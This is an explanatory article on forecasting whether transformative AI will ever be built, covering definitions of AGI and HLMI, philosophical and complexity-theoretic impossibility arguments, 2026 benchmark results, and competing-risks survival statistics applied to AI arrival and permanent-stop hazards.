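# Competing risks that could prevent transformative AI from ever being built

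## What "never" means in a forecast of transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Computer scientists have polled one another about when machines of roughly this power will arrive since at least the early 1970s, and they have usually answered with a year, or with a probability for each of several years. A full answer also includes the probability that such machines will never arrive. People may be unable to build them however long they try, or may be stopped first by human extinction, or by a collapse of civilization, a government ban or a decline in research that proves permanent. Forecasters who give a probability of "never" do not always mean the same thing by it, partly because they have different machines in mind and partly because they make different assumptions about the world in which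 people are trying to build them.

### Transformative AI, AGI and HLMI

The definition of transformative AI goes back to Karnofsky (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* roughly defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and lists three kinds of system that would quite likely qualify. The first could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that drives such a transition. The second could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that accounted for over half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people. The third is a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver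 of the transition itself.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ in the details. A later Open Philanthropy report on the timing of AGI considers programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on one wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, uses a more exact definition. Under that definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

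The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term used in expert surveys, has become stricter. Müller and Bostrom (2016) coined the term in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* because "human-level intelligence" tended to put respondents off. Their HLMI "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) required unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, except tasks such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. They also told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption.

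The choice of target changes the probability of "never", sometimes a great deal. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be the least restrictive of these targets. One of his examples is a system that analyses the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science on the scale of the Scientific Revolution, without matching people in most other domains. Someone who doubts that a machine will ever rewire an old house better and more cheaply than an electrician should therefore give a high probability that HLMI, as Grace and colleagues define it, never arrives, but may give a low probability that transformative AI never does.

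HLMI could also arrive without transforming society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates the first existence of a capability from its use in ordinary products and from the onset of measurable effects on society. If a laboratory built a system able to do every job but the world forbade anyone to use it, HLMI would have arrived, since only feasibility counts, but the transition in Karnofsky's rough definition would not have happened. Whether the system would meet his detailed definition is arguable, because two of his three kinds of system qualify by what they are capable of, and he conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other.

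Forecasts can differ widely even when the outcomes they describe seem nearly the same. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2047. It gave a 50% chance of "full automation of labor", meaning machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, only by 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the gap surprised the surveyors, who do not know what accounts for it.

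### Impossible, or stopped first

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If the conjecture is true, transformative AI could never arrive for only two reasons. Either no possible technology provides it, or development effectively ceases before people get there.

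Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. First, a technology might be consistent with physical law but so hard to develop that it stays out of reach after an indefinitely long effort. For a forecaster, this case belongs with impossibility, because people fail however long they try. Second, people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though science in general continues. A permanent ban on advanced AI while other research flourished would be an example, and it belongs with the events that stop AI. But anyone who expects a ban to last forever has to answer the reasoning behind the conjecture, which is that general advances should eventually make even a neglected route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

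The impossible share is the probability that transformative AI would never arrive even if nothing interrupted the work. The pre-empted share is the probability that some event permanently prevents AI that would otherwise have arrived. The distinction is not always clear. If transformative AI took ten million years of research, it would be possible in principle, but something would stop the work first in nearly every future, since no species can count on lasting that long. A strict reading would put all of those futures in the pre-empted share, where they would not help a reader judge the danger from pandemics or wars. It is more sensible to count such a technology as impossible for practical purposes and state the cutoff.

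Human extinction is the clearest example of an event that could stop AI research for good. A collapse of civilization counts only if nobody rebuilds far enough to resume the research. A ban or a loss of research capacity, for instance through a shrinking population, counts only if it is permanent. The past "AI winters", in which progress slowed and the field lay dormant for a time, do not qualify. Sarma and colleagues think another winter is plausible, and they list a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash among the possible causes. Another winter would delay transformative AI, but it would add to the probability of "never" only if it did not end.

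### Competing events, hazards and conditions

Medical statisticians have terms for this problem. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data in the Presence of Competing Risks* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) defines a competing risk, or competing event, as one whose occurrence precludes the event of interest. For example, a patient who dies of cancer can never die of heart disease. In a forecast of transformative AI, the event of interest is its arrival, and the competing risks include extinction and an unrecovered collapse.

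The hazard of an event is the rate at which it happens at a given moment among cases where neither it nor a competing event has happened yet. If 1,000 people reach their eightieth birthday and 50 of them die before the next one, the hazard of death at eighty is about 5% a year. The hazard of a competing event in 2060 is likewise its rate among futures that reach 2060 without transformative AI or a competing event. A catastrophe that comes after transformative AI, however serious, adds nothing to the probability that it is never built.

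Forecasters who ignore competing events overestimate the probability of the event they are forecasting. Austin and colleagues estimated the chance of cardiovascular death within five years for patients admitted to Ontario hospitals with heart failure. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method, treats patients who die of something else like patients who move away, as lost to the study but still at risk of cardiovascular death. It gave 43.0%. The cumulative incidence, which treats patients who die of something else as no longer at risk, was 36.8%. The higher figure applies at best to a hypothetical world in which these patients can die only of cardiovascular disease. A forecaster who estimates the probability of transformative AI by each year as though nothing could stop the work is drawing the same kind of curve, which we can call the naive arrival curve.

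The method that gave 43.0% implicitly assumes that every patient would have the event if the study went on long enough. That assumption fails for AI in every future where the technology is impossible, so even the naive curve may level off below 100%.

A conditional forecast assumes that something holds, while an unconditional forecast does not. A bookmaker may give the home team a 60% chance of winning if the match goes ahead. If there is a 10% chance that rain cancels the match, the unconditional chance of a home win is 54%.

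Many forecasts of AI exclude competing risks by assumption. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and Grace and colleagues attached the same condition to their question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though not to the one about full automation of labor. Forecasters can also mix conditional and unconditional forecasts without noticing. AI Futures, a group that publishes a model of AI timelines, acknowledged in 2026 that its documentation had implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its members had explicitly assumed that there would be none. The group now makes all its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible.

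### One hundred futures

In a hypothetical set of 100 futures, with numbers chosen only for illustration, transformative AI is impossible in 10. In another 8 it is possible, but some event permanently stops the work before anyone succeeds. In the remaining 82 it arrives.

| Kind of future | Number | Does AI arrive? | Would it arrive if nothing stopped the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is impossible | 10 | No | No |
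| AI is possible, but something stops it for good | 8 | No | Yes |
| AI arrives | 82 | Yes | Yes |
| **Arrivals** | | **82** | **90** |
| **Never** | | **18** | **10** |

If a forecaster expects transformative AI to arrive in 82 of 100 possible futures, to be stopped by some event in 8, and to go unbuilt for other reasons in 10, the forecaster's chance of never is 18%. If the forecaster is asked to assume that nothing stops AI, the 8 interrupted futures count as arrivals, because people would have built AI in them had the event not happened. The forecaster then reports 90 arrivals and a 10% chance of never. Neither figure is a mistake, but a reader can misuse them by taking the 10% for the whole chance of never, or by adding the 8 percentage points to the 18%, which already includes them, and getting 26%.

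The words "assume that nothing stops it" can also mean discarding the 8 interrupted futures and counting only the other 92, of which 82, or 89%, contain AI. That is how often AI arrives in futures that happen to escape interruption, whereas the 90% is how often it would arrive if somebody removed the interruptions. The one-point difference hardly matters here. But if AI was stopped in 40 futures and arrived in 50, discarding the interrupted futures would give 50 out of 60, or 83%, while removing the interruptions would still give 90%.

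### What moves each number

A forecaster who reports only the total of 18 leaves out useful information, because the 10 and the 8 respond to different evidence. Arguments about whether a computer can do what a brain does, advances in AI, and the lack of success to date all bear on the 10. The framework in the Open Philanthropy report spreads its initial weight over several hypotheses, including that AGI is impossible, and then shifts the weight according to how well each one fits the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. Impossibility fits that fact perfectly, so its weight rises a little with every year of failure and would fall to zero if somebody succeeded.

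Evidence about the pre-empted share comes from how often species die out, whether societies recover from collapse, how long treaties hold, and what happens to birth rates. A new record on a programming test bears on it only indirectly, because if AI is nearer, a catastrophe has less time to come first. The share depends on the expected arrival date as well as on the dangers themselves, so a forecaster who makes that date decades earlier should usually lower the share.

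The policies differ too. No law can make an impossible technology possible, but tighter control of dangerous pathogens could lower the 8, and a worldwide treaty against advanced AI could raise it. The 18 futures also differ for the people in them. If the technology is impossible or under a lasting ban, people will still need pensions and hospitals, and governments can plan for that, but after extinction there would be nobody to plan for.

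### Not by 2100

Many forecasts stop at a horizon, often 2100, but an event that has not happened by then may still happen later. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 82 of 100 possible futures, and in 12 of those it arrives after 2100. A forecaster who looks only as far as 2100 would count 70 arrivals and 30 futures without transformative AI, but it never arrives in just 18 of those 30.

Müller and Bostrom report that the organizers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College asked participants when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". If the organizers had offered a single option for everything beyond fifty years, 81% would have chosen it, and the results would not have shown that half of that group expected such machines eventually.

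The same caution applies to the figures in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The remaining 20% includes the chance that AGI arrives later, say in 2120, and the chance that it exists by 2100 but at least half the panel doesn't recognize it. It therefore isn't an estimate of the chance that AGI is never built. The experts' median year of 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, so it implies a probability of roughly 40% by 2050, though combining the medians of two separate answers gives only an approximation.

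The Open Philanthropy report's central case gives AGI a 20% probability by 2100, in a calculation that deliberately sets aside evidence about how close AI has come to it. The report puts an initial weight of only 10% on AGI being impossible, so most of the remaining 80% is the probability that AGI arrives after 2100. Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire distinguished late arrival from never by letting respondents choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

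## Never because the technology cannot be built

A technology can be impossible in several senses, and not all of them justify an answer of "never". Strict impossibility means that logic or physical law rules the technology out. Alan Turing showed in 1936, for example, that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. Practical impossibility means that building the technology would take more resources than any civilization could muster. Impossibility by current methods means only that today's techniques will fail. If language models are a dead end, that is a reason to expect transformative AI later, but it is not enough reason to expect it never, because researchers can change their methods. Many arguments for giving impossibility a share of the probability are presented as proofs of strict impossibility but establish, at most, a limit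 on current methods.

### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticizing AI research in 1965 and developed his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programmers of that period mostly gave computers explicit facts and rules, but Dreyfus argued that much human expertise does not take that form. Michael Polanyi had already made the general point that "We can know more than we can tell". A driver merging into heavy traffic, for example, responds to the whole situation out of long practice and could not write down a procedure that would let a novice do the same, so a programmer would have no rules to give a computer.

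Dreyfus's argument is a good one against writing rules by hand, but it is much weaker against machine learning, in which a program learns from examples and nobody has to state a rule. Few people could explain how they tell a wolf from a husky, yet by 2012 a neural network had learned to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, by what they showed. His argument still has force for physical skills, because recorded examples of them are scarce. That scarcity could keep robots out of many trades for a long time, but it would not stop an AI from transforming the world through scientific research.

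### Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with mechanical rules and enough arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unprovable. The philosopher John Lucas, in a 1959 paper, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), used this to argue that no program can capture everything a human mathematician can prove. Suppose that a program F did. Gödel's method produces a statement G that F cannot prove if F is consistent. The mathematician can examine F and see that G is true, and so can do something that F cannot.

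Most scholars reject the argument because of the step where the mathematician "sees" that G is true. Gödel's proof shows that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and nobody has shown that people could know this about a program complicated enough to match their own reasoning. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so a faithful copy of one might be inconsistent, and the theorem does not apply to inconsistent systems.

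Even a sound version of Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem would do little to raise the probability that transformative AI is impossible to build. An AI that discovered new materials would not need to be able to settle every statement of arithmetic. Penrose also attributed the human advantage over computers to quantum processes in the brain, and engineers might one day use the same processes in a machine that is not a conventional computer.

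### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argue that an AGI would have to be able to hold a human dialogue, that computers can run only mathematical models, and that no such model can capture how people behave in dialogue. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) extends the argument to the whole human organism, which they class as a complex system, meaning one that evolves, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no stable set of possible states. They argue in *Why machines do not understand* (2023) that a computer can at best emulate part of such a system, as a forecast emulates part of the weather.

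The formal core of the argument is about ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) borrows a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. A gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But the wealth of a player who wins and loses equally often shrinks by about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply it by 0.9 (1.5 × 0.6). After 100 rounds, an initial $100 has become about $13,000 on average, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents.

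Machine learning depends on the related assumption that future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Otherwise, a program's record on those examples is not a guide to its future performance. Landgrebe and Smith think human life never satisfies this assumption, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data do not contain.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, responds to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He separates an "epistemic cannot", meaning that nobody knows a way to model complex systems, from a "logical cannot", meaning that no such way could exist. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical version but support it with evidence for the epistemic one. They offer no proof comparable to Turing's. They grant that mathematicians will discover new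 kinds of model, but cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg against the possibility of a sufficiently radical advance. Rapaport points out that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have said much the same about calculus.

He also doubts that an AGI needs a perfect model of anything. Human drivers have accidents, and people in emergencies sometimes misunderstand a cry for help. People get by with partial models of a complex world, so a machine might too. Landgrebe and Smith respond that the brain can react adequately to new situations without preparation, an ability they call intelligence. But naming the ability does not explain why a machine could not have it. Their comparison with the weather does not help them much either, since airlines and farmers rely on partial forecasts.

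The second edition of their book adds an argument close to Dreyfus's, that suitable training data could never exist for the practical intelligence we use unconsciously. This may be true of written records, but a robot can generate data by practising, and whether it can generate enough depends on the cost.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a different kind of argument, a mathematical proof of practical impossibility. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person can exist. But they claim that finding it by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic effort could succeed. Searching every 100-bit program at a billion billion programs a second would take about 40,000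 years, and every additional 10 bits would multiply that by about a thousand.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has a perfect record of situations and what people do in them, and who can use any learning method, present or future. Ingenia must find a program, below some maximum size, that responds to new situations as a person might slightly more often than chance. They call this task AI-by-Learning and connect it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone receives pairs of inputs and outputs and must tell whether a short, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, with a guarantee that one of the two is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved this problem intractable. Anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, by running the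 learning method on the pairs and checking whether the resulting program beats chance on fresh ones. AI-by-Learning must therefore also be intractable.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, disputes the assumption that human behaviour can be treated as an arbitrary distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The proof needs a learning method that works for every such distribution, because Perfect-vs-Chance may involve any of them. But human behaviour is one particular distribution with a great deal of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow grammar. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on the patterns in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the difficulty of Perfect-vs-Chance would not show that learning human behaviour is difficult.

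Guerzhoy shows how much the assumption matters by replacing human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks do it. It would even show that no method could learn to separate dark images from bright ones. Van Rooij and colleagues established a worst-case result, that some relationships exist that no method can learn, and computer scientists have known this in broad terms since the 1980s.

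Someone trying to repair the proof might argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so some human behaviour is as hard to learn as a code is to break. Guerzhoy replies that people do such work with pen and paper, and that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. A repair would also have to define "human-like" mathematically and account for learning methods whose built-in tendencies happen to suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is possible.

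*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, repeated the claim in June 2026. Even a repaired proof would apply only to machines that imitate people, and transformative AI need not imitate people. For example, a program that learns by trial and error, checking its own mathematical proofs, does not have to reproduce what a person would have written.

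### What the human brain proves

A common reply to claims of strict impossibility is that human brains exist. A brain weighs less than 1.5 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and does everything that definitions of AGI require, so the laws of physics permit general intelligence. A stronger version uses the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a conjecture that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. It states that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer could simulate it.

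Landgrebe and Smith object that nobody has proved the principle, and that a simulation would need the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle. They do not weaken the simpler reply, because Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and agree that the brain is physical. Evolution also produced brains without a mathematical model of them, which makes it harder to insist that engineers need one.

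The existence of brains makes it very unlikely that transformative AI is strictly impossible, but it is weaker evidence against practical impossibility. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and the lives of an enormous number of animals, and nobody knows how much of that work engineers can skip. Unlike digital computers, brains grow, live in bodies and work through continuous chemical processes. If intelligence depended on some feature that was ruinously expensive for digital machines to copy, brains would still prove that an artificial brain is possible, but not that an affordable program is.

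### AI in the autumn of 2026

Recent results are evidence about whether building the technology is practically impossible, because they show what a given amount of effort achieves. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can find its way through unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026 and revised in April, gave the best AI score at the test's release as 0.50%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation on 3 September, reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The model reached 99.9% with context-management features that OpenAI designed, but 62.7% is the like-for-like comparison with the earlier score.

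The research organization Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, the hardest of which make up Tier 4. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from different versions of the problem set, because Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

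METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though METR later found that its method had inflated recent figures by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reported at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

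Landgrebe and Smith have reasons to distrust such scores. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, it found material flaws in 59.4% of them, and some models could reproduce reference solutions they had evidently seen in training. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which draws on code that is not public, when it was released. Comparable models scored more than 70% on the older test, though the new tasks were also harder. But Landgrebe and Smith accept that a flawed test does not show that machines lack the ability being tested. They also predict that machines will fail on tests that developers cannot train for. The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 counts against that prediction, though not decisively, since developers may have trained their models on similar environments.

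None of these results shows that transformative AI is possible. All three tests use tasks that a computer can present and somebody can mark as right or wrong. A model that passes them might still fail at running a hospital ward or at a research project whose goal changes halfway through, and METR's measure requires success only half the time. The results are strong evidence, though, against the view that machines could never solve unfamiliar puzzles or advanced mathematical problems.

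Several prominent sceptics doubt current methods more than they doubt that transformative AI can be built. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) quotes LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, September 2026). Rapaport cites Marcus in support of combining statistical learning with older, rule-based techniques. If the sceptics are right, transformative AI will arrive later or by another route, so their objections add little to the probability that it cannot be built.

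### How progress changes both parts of "never"

The more surprising a result would be if transformative AI were impossible, the more it should lower the probability that transformative AI is impossible. As an illustration, suppose that transformative AI is impossible in 10 of 100 futures, and that machines would achieve the results of 2026 in 3 of those 10 and in 81 of the other 90. Once they achieve those results, 84 futures remain, and transformative AI is impossible in 3 of them, or 3.6%. But if the supposed obstacle lies in settings such as hospital wards and building sites, machines might well achieve the same results anyway. If they did so in 8 of those 10 futures, the probability would fall only to 9%.

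Progress also leaves less time for a competing event to happen first. Suppose that such events have a combined hazard of 0.2% a year, and that transformative AI, if possible, is 50 years away. If it is possible, the chance that one of these events happens first is about 9.5%. With a 10% chance that transformative AI is impossible, the total chance that it is never built is about 18.6%. If progress cuts the chance that it is impossible to 3.6% and the wait to ten years, the total falls to about 5.5%, provided that faster progress does not itself make a catastrophe more likely.

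A forecaster who agrees with LeCun might accept the 3.6% but still expect to wait 50 years while researchers find another method. The chance that transformative AI is never built would then be about 13%, mostly because of events that stop the work.

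## The probability that AI arrives before something stops it

If transformative AI can be built, it will arrive only if people succeed before some event permanently stops the work. If a forecaster knew that success was exactly 50 years away, they would only need to estimate the risk of a stop during those 50 years. But the arrival date is uncertain, and either AI or a permanent stop could come in any year. The forecaster therefore needs to calculate the cumulative incidence of AI, which is the probability that it arrives by a given date and before any competing event.

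### Counting futures year by year

Suppose that transformative AI has a hazard of 2% a year and that permanent stops of every kind have a combined hazard of 0.3% a year. Start with 100,000 possible futures at the beginning of 2027. During that year, AI arrives in 2,000 of them and something permanently stops the work in 300. Neither has happened in the other 97,700, and in 2028 the two percentages apply to those futures rather than to the original 100,000.

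| Year | Futures still waiting on 1 January | AI arrives | Work stops for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 300 |
| 2028 | 97,700 | 1,954 | 293 |
| 2029 | 95,453 | 1,909 | 286 |

By the end of 2029, AI has arrived in 5,863 futures, or 5.9%, and something has stopped it in 879. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004) describe the same procedure for patients in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*. For each interval, they multiply the probability that a patient has had no event of any kind before it by the probability that such a patient has the event of interest during it. The cumulative incidence is the sum of these products up to the date in question.

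The hazard of AI is a forecaster's degree of belief. Doctors can estimate a hazard by counting deaths among thousands of patients, but there is only one world in which to observe whether AI arrives. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, an AGI report that Coefficient Giving published when it was called Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson describes his figures as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains that his framework treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant probability of producing AGI, much like the column of arrivals in the table.

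### From the table to a formula

Events can happen at any time of year, so statisticians shrink the interval until the sum becomes an integral. The cause-specific hazard of AI, h_AI(s), is the rate at which AI arrives at time s among futures where it has not yet arrived and nothing has stopped the work. The cause-specific hazard of a permanent stop, h_stop(s), is the rate of stops at time s among those same futures. Both rates are per year and may change over time.

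If several events could stop the work, h_stop is the sum of their separate hazards. *Competing Risks* (Rodríguez, 2001) explains that hazards add up because each failure has exactly one cause. If two causes could occur at the same moment, their combination counts as a separate cause.

To show how hazards convert into probabilities, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, uses a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The probability that the year passes without the event is e^(−0.12), or about 89%, where e is about 2.718. The probability that the event happens within the year is therefore about 11%. This is slightly less than 12% because an event that happens in March cannot happen for the first time in June.

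When two events are possible, the probability that neither has happened depends on both hazards:

S(s) = exp(−∫₀ˢ [h_AI(u) + h_stop(u)] du)

S(s) is the probability that, by time s, AI has not arrived and nothing has stopped the work. The integral adds up the total hazard at each moment u from today (time 0) to time s. The notation exp(−x) means e^(−x).

AI can arrive at time s only in a future that has reached s with neither event behind it. As a proportion of all futures, the rate of arrivals at s is therefore h_AI(s) × S(s), just as the 1,954 arrivals of 2028 were 2% of the 97,700 futures still waiting. Adding up these rates from today to a date t gives the cumulative incidence:

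F_AI(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h_AI(s) S(s) ds

F_AI(t) is the probability that AI has arrived by time t, before anything stops it, and ds is the tiny interval of time to which each rate applies.

If both hazards are constant, the integral reduces to a formula that Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, use for an imaginary clinical trial:

F_AI(t) = h_AI / (h_AI + h_stop) × (1 − exp(−(h_AI + h_stop) t))

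The part after the multiplication sign is the probability that either AI or a permanent stop has happened by t, and the fraction is the share of that probability due to AI. In the illustrative case, t is the 74 years to the end of 2100. Over that time, a total hazard of 2.3% a year adds up to 1.702, so the probability that one or the other has happened is 1 − e^(−1.702), or 81.8%. AI accounts for 2 of the 2.3 percentage points, or 87.0%, so the cumulative incidence of AI by 2100 is 71.1% and that of permanent stops is 10.7%. In the remaining 18.2% of futures, people are still trying to build AI at the end of 2100.

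### The naive curve

The naive arrival curve leaves h_stop out:

1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h_AI(s) ds)

With a hazard of 2% a year, the naive forecast gives a 77.2% probability of AI by 2100, which is 6.1 percentage points higher than the cumulative incidence. In the table, this forecast would carry 98,000 futures into 2028 instead of 97,700, because it treats the 300 stopped futures as if AI could still arrive in them.

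The naive curve can never be lower than the cumulative incidence, F_AI(t). Both are sums of arrival rates. In the naive curve, h_AI(s) is multiplied only by the probability that AI has not arrived by s. In F_AI(t), it is multiplied by S(s), which is that probability times exp(−∫h_stop). This extra factor is 1 if there has been no danger of a stop and less than 1 otherwise, so each term in the naive sum is at least as large as the matching term in F_AI(t). The gap between the curves therefore cannot shrink over time. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) proves both results for curves estimated from data.

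The gap is easy to interpret if AI's progress is independent of the events that could stop it, though nobody can test that assumption. Something stops the work before 2100 in 10.7% of futures. These include the 6.1% of all futures in which AI would otherwise have arrived by 2100, which a naive forecaster wrongly counts as arrivals. In the remaining 4.6%, AI would not have arrived by 2100 anyway.

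The gap depends on when the stops happen as well as how many there are. Espuny-Pujol compares two imaginary groups of 100 patients each. Over six years, 30 patients in each group relapse and 40 die without relapsing, so the cumulative incidence of relapse is 30% in both. If all the deaths come first, only 60 patients are left when the relapses begin, so the naive estimate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. If all the relapses come first, the naive estimate is the correct 30%.

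The chance of AI by 2100 depends on when the hazard of something stopping it is highest, as well as on the total hazard. A stop hazard of 0.3% a year adds up to 0.222 over 74 years. If all of that hazard fell in the first ten years, at 2.22% a year, the chance of AI by 2100 would be 63.7%. If it all fell in the last ten years, the chance would be 76.7%, close to the 77.2% given by a naive curve that ignores the hazard. Someone who thinks the next decade is unusually dangerous, perhaps because of the risk of nuclear war, therefore has more reason to distrust a naive curve than someone who expects the same total danger late in the century.

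Naive curves for several events can also add up to more than 100%, which makes no sense when only one of the events can happen first. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* (Kim, 2024) describes 81 patients who received stem-cell transplants from donors after intensive preparatory treatment. The naive estimates of three-year risk were 58% for death from the treatment and 50% for relapse, a total of 108%, even though some of the patients were still alive and free of disease. The cumulative incidences were 50% and 30%, a total of 80%.

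The naive figures overlap because one assumes that nobody dies of the treatment and the other that nobody relapses. A patient who would have relapsed under the first assumption and died of the treatment under the second counts towards both. In the illustrative AI case, the naive chances by 2100 are 77.2% for AI and 19.9% for a permanent stop. These add up to 97.1%, although one of the two events has happened by then in only 81.8% of futures. By 2105 the sum passes 100%.

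Austin and colleagues had five years of death records for all 16,237 heart-failure patients in their study, so the share who died of cardiovascular disease can be calculated directly. It was 5,970 patients, or 36.8%, which matches the cumulative incidence. The naive estimate is 43.0% because it treats the 4,245 patients who died of other causes as if they could still die of cardiovascular disease.

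Austin and colleagues advise researchers to take competing events seriously once they affect more than 10% of subjects. In the illustrative case, the probability that something stops AI by 2100 is just above that level. Even specialists often ignore competing events. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from leading medical journals, all in populations prone to competing events, and found naive estimates, which don't account for those events, in 24.

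The naive curve is still useful for estimating how soon AI would arrive if nothing could stop the research. Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2006), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, trace the study of competing risks to a similar question from the eighteenth century, when Bernoulli investigated how eradicating smallpox would change death rates. The estimate could help a laboratory plan its next ten years of work, but a government that wants to know whether AI will actually arrive needs the cumulative incidence.

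### The subdistribution hazard

Many medical papers use another rate, the subdistribution hazard, which a forecaster could easily mistake for the cause-specific hazard. It is the rate at which the event of interest happens among everyone who has not yet had that event, including those who have already had a competing event. Patients who have died of cancer would therefore still count as at risk of cardiovascular death, and futures in which humanity is extinct would still count as at risk of AI.

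Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause-specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, note that most people find this enlarged group unnatural. They show that the subdistribution hazard equals the cause-specific hazard multiplied by the share of the group that has not had a competing event. In the illustrative case, AI has not arrived by the end of 2100 in 28.9% of futures, and people are still working on it in 18.2%, so the share is 63%. The subdistribution hazard of AI has therefore fallen from 2% to about 1.3% a year, even though researchers still at work are as likely to succeed each year as before.

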